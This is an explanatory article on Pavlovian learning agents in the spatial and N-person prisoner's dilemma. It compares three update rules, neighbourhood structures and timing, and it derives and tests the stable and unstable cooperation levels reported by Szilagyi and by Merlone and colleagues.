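# Pavlovian agents and neighbourhood structure in the spatial prisoner's dilemma

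## What is a Pavlovian agent in a spatial prisoner's dilemma?

A Pavlovian agent tends to repeat an action after a good payoff and drop it after a bad one. It makes no plans and needs no information about anyone else's payoff. Since the late 1980s, researchers in game theory, physics and the social sciences have used such agents to study how cooperation arises. In the spatial version, many agents sit on a grid or network and repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours, and researchers measure the share that ends up cooperating. That share depends on who counts as a neighbour and on what "Pavlovian" means in the model, because researchers have used the name for at least three different rules.

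### The game for two and for many

The prisoner's dilemma is a game for two players, each of whom chooses to cooperate or to defect without knowing the other's choice. In the usual story the police hold two suspects apart and offer each a deal to testify against the other; silence is cooperation, testimony is defection. If both cooperate, each receives the reward R. If both defect, each receives the punishment P. If only one defects, the defector receives the temptation T and the cooperator the sucker's payoff S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Power (2009), in *A Spatial Agent-Based Model of N-Person Prisoner's Dilemma Cooperation*, gives the customary numbers, with the row player's payoff first:

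| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R, R = 3, 3 | S, T = 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | T, S = 5, 0 | P, P = 1, 1 |

A player who defects gets 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Defection is therefore better whatever the other player does, and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. Yet both players would prefer mutual cooperation, which gives each of them 3 instead of 1. For repeated play, *Pavlovian Prisoner's Dilemma in one-dimensional cellular automata* (Pereira and Martinez, 2009) adds the condition 2R > T + S, which ensures that two players do better by cooperating steadily than by taking turns exploiting each other. The condition holds here because 2R is 6 and T + S is 5.

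The N-person prisoner's dilemma puts each agent against a group. Write C(m) for what a cooperator receives and D(m) for what a defector receives when m of the N agents cooperate. Szilagyi (2009), in *N-Person Prisoners' Dilemmas*, takes two conditions from the psychologist Robyn Dawes:

- D(m) > C(m + 1), for every m from 0 to N − 1
- C(N) > D(0)

The upper line uses both m and m + 1 because it compares the two payoffs open to an agent while everyone else's behaviour stays fixed. If m of the other agents cooperate, the total number of cooperators is m when the agent defects and m + 1 when it cooperates. In the lower line, universal cooperation has a higher payoff than universal defection.

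Summing two-player games over a group gives a game of this kind. If five agents each play the matrix above against the other four, a defector facing m cooperators receives 5m + (4 − m), or 4 + 4m, while a cooperator facing m cooperators receives 3m. The defector therefore receives 4 + m more at every m, yet each agent receives 12 if everyone cooperates and only 4 if everyone defects. *Gossip Agents* (2026) extends the two-player game in this way and explains that, generally, defection gives a higher total payoff because it gives a higher payoff in every pairwise game.

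Many models replace the head count m by the cooperation ratio x, the share of the relevant agents who cooperate. Merlone, Sandbank and Szidarovszky (2013), in *Equilibria analysis in social dilemma games with Skinnerian agents*, derive their results for payoff functions of any shape and then work out the case of straight lines:

C(x) = S + (R − S)x  and  D(x) = P + (T − P)x

At the ends of the lines, a cooperator gets S when x = 0 and R when x = 1, and a defector gets P and T respectively. Power, who simulates a small town in Newfoundland, uses C = 2x − 1 and D = 2x − 0.5, so T = 1.5, R = 1, P = −0.5 and S = −1. In small groups, it matters whether x includes the agent itself. If it does, switching to cooperation raises x by 1/N, which on these lines adds 2/N to the agent's payoff, while moving from the D line to the C line subtracts 0.5. In a group of three, cooperation would then give the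 higher payoff and there would be no dilemma, even though the D line is above the C line everywhere. Power avoids this by counting only the neighbours.

Power also stresses that the N-person game is more than an enlarged two-player game, which is only partly right as far as payoffs go. Szilagyi cites a 1973 result by Hamburger that the group game can be broken up into two-player games exactly when both payoff functions are linear. Power's are linear, and a cooperator's payoff, S + (R − S)x, is its average payoff over separate games with each neighbour. The remaining difference in the linear case is that the agent must choose one action for the whole group.

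### Neighbours, networks and timing

On a square grid with one agent in each cell, the von Neumann neighbourhood consists of the four cells that share a side with the agent's own. The Moore neighbourhood adds the four diagonal cells, for a total of eight. Szilagyi extends the Moore neighbourhood in layers. A neighbourhood of depth d includes every cell within d rows and d columns of the agent, or (2d + 1)² − 1 neighbours, which gives 8, 24 and 48 for the first three depths. The largest neighbourhood covers the whole grid. Szilagyi's grid has edges, so at depth one an agent in the corner has only three neighbours. Other models join opposite edges so that every agent has the same number of neighbours.

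Pereira and Martinez arrange the agents in a ring, where each plays with an equal number of neighbours on its left and right. They argue that an agent's payoff depends only on how many of its neighbours cooperate, not on their positions, so a ring with four neighbours per agent has the same switching points as a von Neumann grid. This is true of a single agent's decision, but the two arrangements still differ because adjacent agents on such a ring have two neighbours in common, while adjacent agents on a von Neumann grid have none.

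A grid is a special kind of network, or graph. Its vertices are the agents, and its edges connect agents that play each other. An agent's degree is the number of edges it has. *Adversarial Scheduling in Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (2008) defines two networks that are very unlike grids. On a line, the agents at the ends have degree one and all others have degree two. On a star, one central agent has an edge to every other agent, and there are no other edges. Neighbourhoods can also change during play. In Power's town, an agent's neighbourhood is everyone within a set distance, such as 50 metres, so it changes as agents walk about. *Gossip Agents* reshuffles the whole population into random groups at the start of every round.

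Models also differ in when agents change their actions. Under simultaneous updating, all agents play, work out their next actions from the same state of the grid, and change together. Under one-at-a-time updating, each agent changes as soon as it has played, so the next agent faces the altered neighbourhood. Szabó and Fáth treat the two as separate classes of model in their review, *Evolutionary games on graphs*. Szilagyi simulates simultaneous updating but concedes that in most social settings people act at different and unrelated times.

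Whether agents update together or in turn can decide the outcome even for two agents. Suppose both are defecting and each switches after receiving P or S. If they update together, both switch to cooperation, receive R, and keep cooperating. If they take turns, one switches to cooperation alone. Its partner now receives T and keeps defecting, while the new cooperator receives S and switches back. The pair returns to mutual defection and never reaches mutual cooperation, because that would require both to switch at once.

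### Where the name comes from

The idea behind Pavlovian agents is older than game theory. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike watched cats learn to escape from boxes by turning a button or pushing a catch. In *Animal Intelligence* (1911), he stated what he called the law of effect: a response that brings the animal satisfaction becomes more likely when the same situation returns, a response that brings discomfort becomes less likely, and the change is larger when the satisfaction or discomfort is larger. He defined a satisfying state as "one which the animal does nothing to avoid", so only observation could show what satisfies a given animal. A game-theoretic model has no animal to observe, so the modeller has to stipulate which payoffs count as good, and the rules called Pavlovian differ in what they stipulate.

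In 1989 Kraines and Kraines brought this type of learning into the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a gradual learner they named Pavlov. *Learning to cooperate with Pavlov* (Kraines and Kraines, 1993) describes a family of strategies that adapt by positive and negative conditioning, much as many animals do. *Evolution of Learning among Pavlov Strategies in a Competitive Environment with Noise* (Kraines and Kraines, 1995) treats the agent that changes its action after a single bad result as one extreme of that family, its "immediate learning" version. Nowak and Sigmund made this version the best-known Pavlov in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (1993), where it did better in simulated evolution than tit-for-tat, the rule of copying the partner's last action. From then on, "Pavlov" could mean either an agent that gradually adjusts its probability of cooperating or one that changes its action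 after any bad result. Szabó and Fáth list Pavlovian strategies and win-stay, lose-shift separately.

The name "Pavlovian" is a poor psychological fit for either rule. Pavlov's dogs learned that food followed a signal, and the food came whatever they did. An agent in these models learns from the consequences of its own action, which is operant conditioning, the subject of B. F. Skinner's work. Merlone and colleagues therefore prefer the word "Skinnerian" for the gradual learner, and they add that it is not the strategy Nowak and Sigmund studied. The same three researchers nevertheless went back to "Pavlovian" in *Applicability of the Analytical Solution to N-Person Social Dilemma Games* (2018). Szilagyi calls the rule a "personality", meaning only a way of choosing the next action.

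### Three rules and one neighbourhood

**The reinforcement rule** gives each agent a probability p of cooperating. After every round p moves in proportion to the payoff:

- after cooperating, the new p is p + αC(x)
- after defecting, the new p is p − βD(x)

The learning factors α and β are small positive numbers, often equal. A reward for defecting lowers p, and a punishment for defecting raises it. The agent then draws its next action at random using the new p. The formula can push p outside the range 0 to 1, so the 2018 model clamps it, resetting it to 0 if it falls below 0 and to 1 if it rises above 1. Power's variant doesn't need clamping. It uses only the sign of a weighted payoff from the last three rounds, and after a rewarded act of cooperation p moves a fraction α of the way to 1. This fraction varies between 0.1 and 1, growing when the agent repeats its action and shrinking when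 it switches.

**The threshold rule** uses an agent's total payoff to decide whether it switches actions, with no probability to adjust. In Fort and Viola's *Spatial patterns and scale freedom in a Prisoner's Dilemma cellular automata*, each agent adds up its payoffs from all its neighbours. It keeps its action if the total is positive, switches if it is negative, and tosses a coin if it is zero. Pereira and Martinez use the same rule except that an agent with a total of zero always switches, so chance enters their model only through the starting arrangement.

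Under the **pairwise rule**, an agent responds to one neighbour at a time. *Population Protocols that Correspond to Symmetric Games* (2009) sets out a version in which, at each step, the two agents on a randomly chosen edge of the network play. T and R count as wins, P and S count as losses, and an agent that loses switches its action. Two cooperators therefore stay as they are, a cooperator and a defector become two defectors, and two defectors become two cooperators. Because both agents in the pair update together, they can leave mutual defection, whereas agents who take turns get stuck in it.

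This comparison of the rules uses an agent on a von Neumann grid with three cooperating neighbours and one defecting neighbour. The payoffs come from Fort and Viola, who set R = 1, P = −1, T = τ and S = −τ, where τ > 1 measures the temptation. The matrix with 5, 3, 1 and 0 is unsuitable because it has no negative payoff, so the threshold rule would count almost nothing as a loss. With τ = 2, T is 2 and S is −2. If the agent cooperated, its total is 3 × 1 − 2 = 1, an average of 0.25 per neighbour. If it defected, its total is 3 × 2 − 1 = 5, an average of 1.25. For the reinforcement rule, p is 0.40 and both learning factors are 0.1.

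| Rule | Next move if the agent cooperated | Next move if the agent defected |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement | p rises to 0.425: cooperates with probability 42.5% | p falls to 0.275: cooperates with probability 27.5% |
| Threshold | Cooperates for certain | Defects for certain |
| Pairwise, one meeting with a random neighbour | Cooperates with probability 75%, defects with probability 25% | Defects with probability 75%, cooperates with probability 25% |

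Under the threshold rule, the agent that cooperated cooperates again, because its three good games outweigh the bad one. Under the reinforcement rule, it receives the same mild reward but is still more likely to defect than cooperate, because its probability of cooperating started below one half and the reward barely raised it. Under the pairwise rule, its next move depends on which neighbour it meets. If it meets the defector, it defects next, however well the other three games would have gone.

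The rules also respond differently to the size of the payoffs. If τ is raised to 4, so that T = 4 and S = −4, the cooperator's total drops to −1. The threshold agent now defects, and the reinforcement agent's p falls to 0.375 instead of rising. The pairwise agent behaves as before, because its rule only distinguishes winning payoffs from losing ones. If τ is instead kept at 2 and 3 is added to all four payoffs, the order T > R > P > S is preserved and a rational player would play the same way, but every total is now positive. Threshold agents then never switch again, and reinforcement agents become more inclined to repeat their last action. Szilagyi likewise notes that under the reinforcement rule, the actual amounts of reward and punishment can matter as much as the relative position of the two payoff curves. Some models therefore make the aspiration level, the dividing line between good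 and bad payoffs, a separate parameter.

### One action for all partners

None of these agents plays Pavlov as defined for two players who meet repeatedly, where a player chooses its action towards a partner based on their last round together. If every agent on a network did that, with a separate action for each neighbour, each edge would be a separate game. A pair of cooperators would go on cooperating, a pair of defectors would both cooperate in the next round, and a mixed pair would both defect in the next round and cooperate in the one after. Barring mistakes, the whole population would be cooperating within two rounds on any network, so neighbourhood structure would make no difference.

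In the spatial models, each agent has a single current action that all its neighbours face, so a meeting between two agents can affect a third. Suppose three agents are in a line, with agents 1 and 2 cooperating and agent 3 defecting. Under the pairwise rule, a meeting between 2 and 3 turns agent 2 into a defector, so agent 1 now has a defecting neighbour even though it took no part in that meeting. If 2 and 3 meet again straight away, both switch to cooperation and the whole line cooperates permanently. If 1 and 2 meet next instead, agent 1 receives S and switches to defection, so all three defect.

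Under the threshold rule with simultaneous updating, the same line never settles. Agent 2 earns 1 from one side and −2 from the other, so it defects. In the next round, agent 1, a cooperator facing a defector, and agent 3, a defector facing a defector, both switch. Agent 2 keeps defecting because T from one neighbour plus P from the other gives it a positive total. From then on, the two end agents swap actions every round while agent 2 defects, so one agent in three cooperates in each round. The cycle is the same for every τ above 1. Without agent 1, agents 2 and 3 would both be cooperating after two rounds.

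## What happens when every agent responds to the whole population?

A population is easiest to analyse when every agent responds to all the others. All cooperators then receive the same payoff C(x) and all defectors the same payoff D(x), where x is the cooperation ratio of the whole population, so an agent's position on the grid makes no difference. Szilagyi and Szilagyi (2002), in *Non-Trivial Solutions to the N-Person Prisoners' Dilemma*, simulated agents under the reinforcement rule and found that their game has "non-trivial but remarkably regular solutions". From most starting points, cooperation falls or rises to a low level and fluctuates around it. If enough agents cooperate at the start, the population instead settles into a mixture of permanent cooperators and defectors.

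### The change in cooperation from one round to the next

Merlone and colleagues derive the change in x by starting with a single agent. Agent i cooperates with probability pᵢ, in which case pᵢ changes by +αC(x). It defects with probability 1 − pᵢ, in which case pᵢ changes by −βD(x). Weighting each change by its probability gives the change to expect:

expected change in pᵢ = αpᵢC(x) − β(1 − pᵢ)D(x)

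Because x is the same for everyone, averaging this over all agents simply replaces pᵢ by the average probability of cooperating. In a large population that average is very close to the share of agents who actually cooperate, which is x. So

change in x = αxC(x) − β(1 − x)D(x)

Cooperation holds steady when the two terms on the right are equal. If the learning factors are also equal, they cancel, which leaves the balance condition:

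xC(x) = (1 − x)D(x)

The left side is the cooperators' total payoff and the right side the defectors', each divided by the number of agents. At balance the two totals are equal. Each defector still receives more than each cooperator, as in any prisoner's dilemma, so the groups must differ in size.

Szilagyi points out that the population can keep changing when the average payoff is zero, because agents react to their own payoffs. In Power's Newfoundland town, cooperators receive C = 2x − 1 and defectors receive D = 2x − 0.5, where x is the fraction of agents cooperating. If a third of the agents cooperate, each cooperator receives −1/3 and each defector 1/6. There are twice as many defectors, so the average is zero. But the cooperators' losses make them less likely to cooperate, and the defectors' gains make them more likely to defect, so x falls.

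The derivation assumes that no clamping takes place, which is roughly right around the low steady state and badly wrong in the frozen mixtures.

### A stable and an unstable solution

With the same two lines and equal learning factors, the change in x is α times

x(2x − 1) − (1 − x)(2x − 0.5) = 4x² − 3.5x + 0.5

The quadratic is zero at x = (3.5 ± √4.25)/8, or 0.1798 and 0.6952. The payoff diagram in Szilagyi's review shows the same two payoff lines, and the review's published solutions, 0.180 and 0.695, are these roots rounded. Szilagyi (2015) writes out the quadratic in *Agent-Based Simulation of Contribution Games* and reports that new simulations confirmed it.

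The sign of the quadratic shows which way cooperation moves from any starting point. The signs of C and D change at 0.5 and 0.25, which divides the range further:

| Cooperation ratio x | Cooperator's payoff | Defector's payoff | Direction of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.180 | negative | negative | rises |
| 0.180 to 0.25 | negative | negative | falls |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | negative | positive | falls |
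| 0.5 to 0.695 | positive | positive | falls |
| 0.695 to 1 | positive | positive | rises |

Cooperation moves towards 0.180 from both sides, so that solution is stable. It moves away from 0.695 on both sides, so that solution is unstable and acts as a threshold. Merlone and colleagues trace a path with learning factors of 0.1, which starts at x = 0.05, moves to 0.0835 and then 0.1071, and approaches 0.180. Near 0.180, each round removes about a fifth of the remaining gap, while near 0.695 each round widens the gap by about a fifth.

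Cooperation rises from 0.05 because defectors there outnumber cooperators 19 to 1. Each cooperator loses 0.9 and each defector only 0.4, but averaged over the whole population, the defectors' losses come to 0.38 per agent and the cooperators' to 0.045. The total push towards cooperation is therefore larger than the push away from it.

The stable level of cooperation can't reach one half in a prisoner's dilemma with straight payoff lines, a result Szilagyi credits to Szidarovszky and Szilagyi (2002), *An analytical study of the N-person prisoners' dilemma*. At x = 0.5 there are as many cooperators as defectors, and each defector receives more than each cooperator, so x falls. The change in x is a quadratic that opens upwards, so it is negative only between its two roots. One half must therefore lie between them, with the stable solution below it and the unstable one above.

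Learning factors affect only the speed of the process when they are equal, but change both solutions when they are unequal. When Merlone and colleagues kept α at 0.1 and cut β, the defectors' learning factor, to 0.01, the stable solution fell to 0.0433 and the unstable one to 0.5249. Defectors who learn slowly hardly react to their small losses at low x, so few of them return to cooperation. They also hardly react to their gains at high x, so a smaller majority of cooperators is enough to make cooperation grow. With the two values exchanged, the solutions are 0.2418 and 0.9401.

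### Fluctuating populations and frozen ones

When the proportion of cooperators is around 0.180, no agent can settle permanently on one action, because both actions bring negative payoffs. A cooperator receives about −0.64 and a defector about −0.14. With a learning factor of 0.1, cooperating lowers an agent's probability of cooperating, p, by 0.064, and defecting raises it by 0.014. Even an agent whose p has reached 0 gets a negative payoff for defecting, so its p starts to rise again.

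Szilagyi describes each agent as acquiring its own probability of cooperating according to its history of random actions. The probabilities differ at any moment, but the formula for a single agent implies that the differences don't last. When x is 0.180, the expected change in pᵢ is positive if pᵢ is below 0.180, negative if it is above, and zero only if it is equal. Every agent therefore keeps drifting back to the same probability, and being a cooperator or a defector is temporary.

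Szilagyi calls the movement of x around 0.180 an oscillation and notes that it is smaller in larger populations, where the agents' random choices cancel out more fully. If each agent cooperated independently with probability 0.18, chance would typically shift x by about 0.004 in a population of 10,000 and by about 0.04 in a population of 100.

In one of Szilagyi's experiments, all agents in the lower half of the grid started as cooperators and all agents in the upper half as defectors. By round 63 the lower half had begun to change, and the change later spread to the whole grid. This happens because cooperators receive negative payoffs once x falls below 0.5, while defectors still receive positive ones until x falls below 0.25. The agents who started as cooperators therefore change first, and they are all in the lower half. The change looks like an infection spreading from below, but distance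 can't be the cause because every agent is a neighbour of every other.

Above 0.695 both actions have positive payoffs, so an agent becomes more likely to repeat whichever action it takes. Suppose all agents start with p = 0.75 and three quarters cooperate in the first round. With a learning factor of 0.1, each cooperator moves up to 0.80 and each defector down to 0.65. The average rises to 0.7625, but the initially identical agents now differ, and the difference tends to grow. Most reach p = 1 after a run of cooperation, while some reach p = 0 after a run of defection. Both groups keep receiving positive payoffs, so neither changes again.

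This is why cooperation stops short of 100%, although x rises to 1 in the formula. In a frozen population with 80% cooperators, the cooperators' payoffs come to 0.48 per member of the population and the defectors' to 0.22, so the balance condition fails and x ought to rise. But the cooperators' probabilities are already at 1 and can't go higher, so x stays where it is. When Merlone and colleagues simulated the rule without clamping, their results matched the formula; with clamping, they obtained the same frozen levels as Szilagyi. The only case of full cooperation that Szilagyi gives is a population in which everyone cooperates from the first round, because it contains no defector whose defection could be reinforced.

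A population can also freeze below the unstable solution, since both payoffs are positive from 0.5 upwards and x falls through that band on its way down from 0.695. Szilagyi's review allows for this possibility, and the 2015 simulations contain a clear case of it. They include curved payoff functions with the same endpoints as the straight ones, so that T = 1.5, R = 1, P = −0.5 and S = −1 throughout, and D(x) is always 0.5 above C(x):

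| Cooperator's payoff C(x) | Stable solution | Unstable solution | Both payoffs positive above |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2x² + 4x − 1 (early cooperators add most) | 0.113 | 0.628 | 0.293 |
| 2x − 1 (all add equally) | 0.180 | 0.695 | 0.5 |
| 2x² − 1 (late cooperators add most) | 0.287 | 0.776 | 0.707 |

With the payoffs in the top row, Szilagyi started a population at 0.6, below the unstable solution, and it stopped at 0.429 instead of falling to 0.113. The paper doesn't explain this result. The reason may be that both payoffs are positive from 0.628 down to 0.293 (last column), which gives agents a long time to lock into one action before cooperators start to lose. In the bottom row that range is narrow, and every run that started below the unstable solution went to the stable one. The four payoffs T, R, P and S don't determine the outcome on their own, since the stable level in the table ranges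 from 0.113 to 0.287 while all four stay the same.

### Adding the same amount to every payoff

Adding a constant k to every payoff would not change a rational player's choices, but it can turn a reinforcement agent's punishments into rewards, or its rewards into punishments if k is negative.

Adding k to both payoff functions adds kx − k(1 − x), or k(2x − 1), to the quadratic above. A bonus (k > 0) pushes x up when cooperators are in the majority and down when they are in the minority, because it strengthens whatever most agents are already doing. A charge (k < 0) pushes x towards one half.

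Szilagyi distinguishes five cases, according to where the two payoff lines lie relative to zero. The table gives one value of k for each, with the solutions of the balance condition between 0 and 1:

| Case | k | C(x) | D(x) | Stable solution | Unstable solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | +1.5 | always positive | always positive | none | 0.566 |
| b | +0.75 | changes sign | always positive | none | 0.604 |
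| c | 0 | changes sign | changes sign | 0.180 | 0.695 |
| d | −1.25 | always negative | changes sign | 0.396 | none |
| e | −2 | always negative | always negative | 0.434 | none |

*Systematic approach to N-person social dilemma games*, by Merlone, Sandbank and Szidarovszky, uses the two ends of the range to show that only the signs of P and R determine which solutions exist. At x = 0 everyone defects and receives P, so the change in x is −βP. If P is negative, cooperation rises from zero to a stable level. If P is positive, universal defection sustains itself. At x = 1 everyone cooperates and receives R, so the change is αR. Universal cooperation therefore sustains itself if R is positive and decays if R is negative.

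In case a, nobody ever receives a negative payoff, so every agent eventually stops changing its action. Szilagyi predicts that a population starting below the unstable solution settles between 0 and that solution, and a population starting above it settles between that solution and 1. A low start can leave hardly any cooperators. With k = 1.5, a learning factor of 0.1 and a starting probability of 0.2, one defection lowers an agent's p to 0.06, and a second lowers it to 0. This fits the simulations Merlone and colleagues published in 2018, in which all agents in the prisoner's dilemma ended up defecting when P and R were both positive.

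In case b, by contrast, cooperators lose when they are few (here, when x is below 0.125), so a small group of permanent cooperators can't survive. If cooperators lose over most of the range of x, the band in which both payoffs are positive may be too narrow to allow any outcome except total defection.

In cases d and e, cooperation always has a negative payoff, so no agent can stay at p = 1 and there are no permanent cooperators. The population goes to the stable solution from any starting point. Szilagyi adds that in case d this solution may be close to total defection if both payoffs are negative only over a narrow range.

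Charging every agent 2 per round thus raises the stable cooperation ratio from 0.180 to 0.434, while a bonus of 0.5 lowers it to zero. The charge also reduces the agents' average payoff from −0.23 to −1.85, because the extra cooperation is worth only about 0.38 to each of them. It increases cooperation by making every agent dissatisfied with its last action. Since most agents were defecting, most of those that switch start cooperating.

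Merlone and colleagues warn that shifting the two payoff lines together can turn a population that settles at one level into one whose outcome depends on its starting point, even though the game is still a prisoner's dilemma by the usual definition. This makes the model harder to apply. A researcher studying a cartel might estimate its members' profits and check that T > R > P > S, but would also need to know the profit at which a firm starts to regret its last decision, which need not be zero.

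### Whether the sensitivity to the starting ratio is chaos

In the original example, a population starting at 0.69 and one starting at 0.71 end up far apart. Szilagyi considers this chaos under the definition in James Gleick's popular book, "sensitive dependence on initial conditions". The phrase is a common summary, but chaos requires this sensitivity throughout the region in which the system moves. In a chaotic system, almost any two nearby starting points soon separate, and neither path settles down. A ball placed near the top of a ridge will also roll into one valley or the other depending on a tiny difference in position, but its motion is not chaotic.

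In Szilagyi's population, starting ratios of 0.10 and 0.11 lead to 0.119 and 0.126 in the next round with a learning factor of 0.1. The gap has already shrunk, and it keeps shrinking as both ratios approach 0.180. Starting ratios of 0.60 and 0.61 drift apart for a while but then come together at the same level. Only a pair on opposite sides of 0.695 ends in two different outcomes. Above that threshold, the frozen levels in Szilagyi's simulations follow the order of the starting ratios, from 0.71 up to 0.90, with no sign of chaos. The review's abstract uses the term "chaos-like" only for other types of agents.

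The formula for x could produce chaos, but only with far larger learning steps. Merlone and colleagues show that x starts to overshoot the stable level and swing around it when (αS − βT)² + 4αβPR exceeds 1. In this example the expression equals 0.0425. They built a cartel model with much larger payoffs, from −14 to −4, to make cooperation swing between about 25% and 75%, but even those swings alternate regularly. Because the formula is quadratic, it can be rescaled into the logistic map, the textbook example of chaos. That map becomes chaotic only when its parameter r exceeds about 3.57, and here r is 1.21. Reaching 3.57 would take a learning factor of about 1.25, and a single payoff of −1 would then change an agent's probability by more than the full range from 0 to 1.

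Very close to 0.695, chance makes the outcome hard to predict. Even among 10,000 agents, the random draws in a single round typically shift x by about 0.005, enough to carry a population across the threshold. Of two runs with the same starting ratio, one can end up fluctuating around 0.180 while the other freezes with a majority of cooperators.

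## Can the outcome be predicted for any population size and payoff function?

Two methods predict the outcome when every agent responds to all the others. One is an algorithm that follows the population round by round. It works for payoff functions of any shape and accounts for clamping, but the computation it needs doubles with every round. The other is a formula for the steady levels of cooperation, which is quick to use but ignores clamping. Neither method needs the population size, which mainly affects how far an actual population deviates from the prediction by chance.

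### Following groups instead of agents

Szilagyi and Szilagyi published the algorithm in 2002, and Szilagyi sets out its steps in the later review. Agents belong to the same group if they have the same probability of cooperating, p, and have just taken the same action. Each round then has three steps:

1. Add up the shares of the cooperating groups to get x, and work out the payoffs C(x) and D(x).
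2. Update each group's p with the reinforcement rule, clamping it where necessary.
3. Split each group in two. A fraction p of its members cooperate next, and the rest defect.

Take the payoffs C = 2x − 1 and D = 2x − 0.5 again, with learning factors of 0.1, and suppose that every agent starts with p = 0.9 and 90% cooperate in the opening round. Cooperators receive 0.8, so their p rises to 0.98. Defectors receive 1.3, so their p falls to 0.77. Splitting both groups gives four, and x in the next round is 0.882 + 0.077 = 0.959. The payoffs are now 0.918 for cooperating and 1.418 for defecting:

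| Group | Share of population | New p | Share that cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.98, cooperating | 0.882 | 1 (clamped from 1.072) | 0.8820 |
| p = 0.98, defecting | 0.018 | 0.838 | 0.0151 |
| p = 0.77, cooperating | 0.077 | 0.862 | 0.0664 |
| p = 0.77, defecting | 0.023 | 0.628 | 0.0144 |

The last column adds up to x = 0.978. Without clamping, the equation for the change in x would give 1.041, which is impossible for a share. The largest group in the table now cooperates for certain and, with x above 0.5, always receives a positive payoff for it, so cooperation can never fall below 88.2% in later rounds.

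There are two groups at the start, four after one round and 2^(t+1) after t rounds. Groups hardly ever merge, because payoffs change from round to round, so an agent's p depends on the order of its past actions as well as their number. Szilagyi reports that 20 rounds took a couple of minutes to compute. After those 20 rounds there are about 2.1 million groups. For a population of 10,000, groups outnumber agents from round 13, and simulating every agent then takes less computation.

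Twenty rounds are often enough near the stable level of 0.180, where only about 1% of the initial gap remains by then. They are too few for a population that starts close to the threshold at 0.695, or for reproducing the 500-round runs in the review. Rounding every p to the nearest thousandth would limit the number of groups to about 2,000 but make the results slightly less accurate.

The prediction is exact only for an infinite population. The algorithm sends precisely 98% of a group one way and 2% the other, while in a finite group the number of cooperators varies by chance. According to Szilagyi, simulations come very close to the predictions even with a few hundred agents.

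### What population size changes

The number of agents, N, doesn't appear in the balance condition, because both sides are averages per agent. It matters through chance. If each agent cooperates independently with probability x, the actual share of cooperators in a single round typically differs from x by about

√(x(1 − x)/N)

At x = 0.18 this gives the shifts mentioned earlier, 0.04 for 100 agents and 0.004 for 10,000, and a shift of 0.008 for 2,500. Making the population a hundred times larger reduces the fluctuations to a tenth of their size.

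The fluctuations around 0.180 stay about as large as the one-round figure, however long the run, because deviations don't build up. With a learning factor of 0.1, an unusually high share of cooperators in one round lowers the average p by only about a fifth of the excess, and the following rounds reverse that drop.

Chance also raises the average slightly, because the change in x is quadratic and deviations above and below the stable level don't quite cancel out. In this example the average rises by about 0.3/N, which is 0.003 for 100 agents and 0.03 for 10. For 100 agents, the infinite-population prediction is therefore good to two decimal places on average, although any single round may be several percentage points away.

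### A formula for unequal learning factors

For straight payoff lines, the balance condition is a quadratic equation. Merlone and colleagues solved it in 2013 for learning factors that may differ, with α for cooperators and β for defectors:

x = [βT − αS − 2βP ± √((βT − αS)² + 4αβPR)] / [2(αR − αS + βT − βP)]

In a prisoner's dilemma where P is negative and R is positive, the minus sign gives the stable level and the plus sign gives the threshold. Both always exist in that case because the expression under the root is positive. T is larger than R and S is lower than P, so βT − αS is larger than βR − αP, which is at least 2√(−αβPR).

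Only the ratio of α to β affects the result. Merlone and colleagues let this ratio vary because equal factors cancel out, so all populations playing the same game would be predicted to reach the same level. They contrast this with a 1994 experiment in which Parks and Vu found different levels of cooperation among people from individualist and collectivist cultures. Unequal learning factors can reproduce such differences, but only within limits. The stable level requires both actions to have negative payoffs, and in the standard example defection has a negative payoff only when x is below 0.25. No pair of learning factors can therefore raise the stable level to 0.25, and the highest that Merlone and colleagues tabulate is 0.2418.

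The formula is derived mathematically and holds only without clamping. Clamping makes the update rule nonlinear, with sharp corners at 0 and 1, and Merlone and colleagues found no comparable equation for that case. Their results for clamped populations come from simulation.

### Testing the formula on 1,600 games

In 2018 Merlone and colleagues looked for the payoffs at which the formula still works with clamping. They fixed R at 1 and P at −1 and varied T and S from −10 to 10, dividing each range into 40 intervals. For each combination they ran one simulation of 2,500 agents on a 50 by 50 grid, in which every agent responded to the whole population. All agents started with p = 0.5, and both learning factors were 0.05. They counted a run as a match if its final cooperation ratio was within 0.01 of the smaller solution.

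The game is a prisoner's dilemma only if T is above 1 and S is below −1, which covers about a fifth of the range. The rest consists of other games with the same four payoffs, such as chicken (T > R > S > P), where mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players. Across all these games the agents behaved in three ways:

- **Fluctuating.** In the prisoner's dilemma and neighbouring games, each agent's p kept moving around a steady level. Merlone and colleagues call these agents "bipartisan".
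- **Locked in.** In games where two players do best by choosing different actions, some agents ended up cooperating permanently and the others defecting permanently ("partisan" agents).
- **Unanimous.** In games where cooperation is the better choice whatever the other player does, everyone ended up cooperating ("unison" agents).

The formula can only work for fluctuating agents, because the others are permanently clamped at 0 or 1.

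The border with the unanimous region is the line T − S = 2. If T − S is between −2 and 2, the quadratic has no real solutions, so x rises from every starting point until everyone cooperates. For other payoffs and learning factors, the solutions are complex when

|βT − αS| < 2√(−αβPR)

The 2018 paper mistakenly prints this inequality with ≥ instead of <, but its special case, |T − S| < 2, is correct. No prisoner's dilemma with a negative P and a positive R crosses this border, for the reason given above.

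Merlone and colleagues place the border with the locked-in region at S = 0. A cooperator never receives a negative payoff above this border, so an agent with p = 1 has no reason to change. The signs of the payoffs suggest a slightly lower border, at S = −1/T when T is large, but runs spaced 0.5 apart in S could not show the difference. This border, too, lies outside the prisoner's dilemma.

Inside the prisoner's dilemma, the simulated level also drifts away from the formula as S becomes more negative, although the agents still fluctuate. Merlone and colleagues drew the third border, which marks this gradual limit, by eye where matches between the two started to become less frequent.

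Some of the mismatches must be due to chance. With T = 5 and S = −1, for example, the formula gives 0.146. With 2,500 agents, chance typically shifts the result of a single round by 0.007, so roughly one run in six would end outside the tolerance of 0.01 even if the formula were perfect. Averaging the last hundred rounds of each run would have removed most of this noise. The same researchers had averaged 1,000 runs per case for the 2013 paper.

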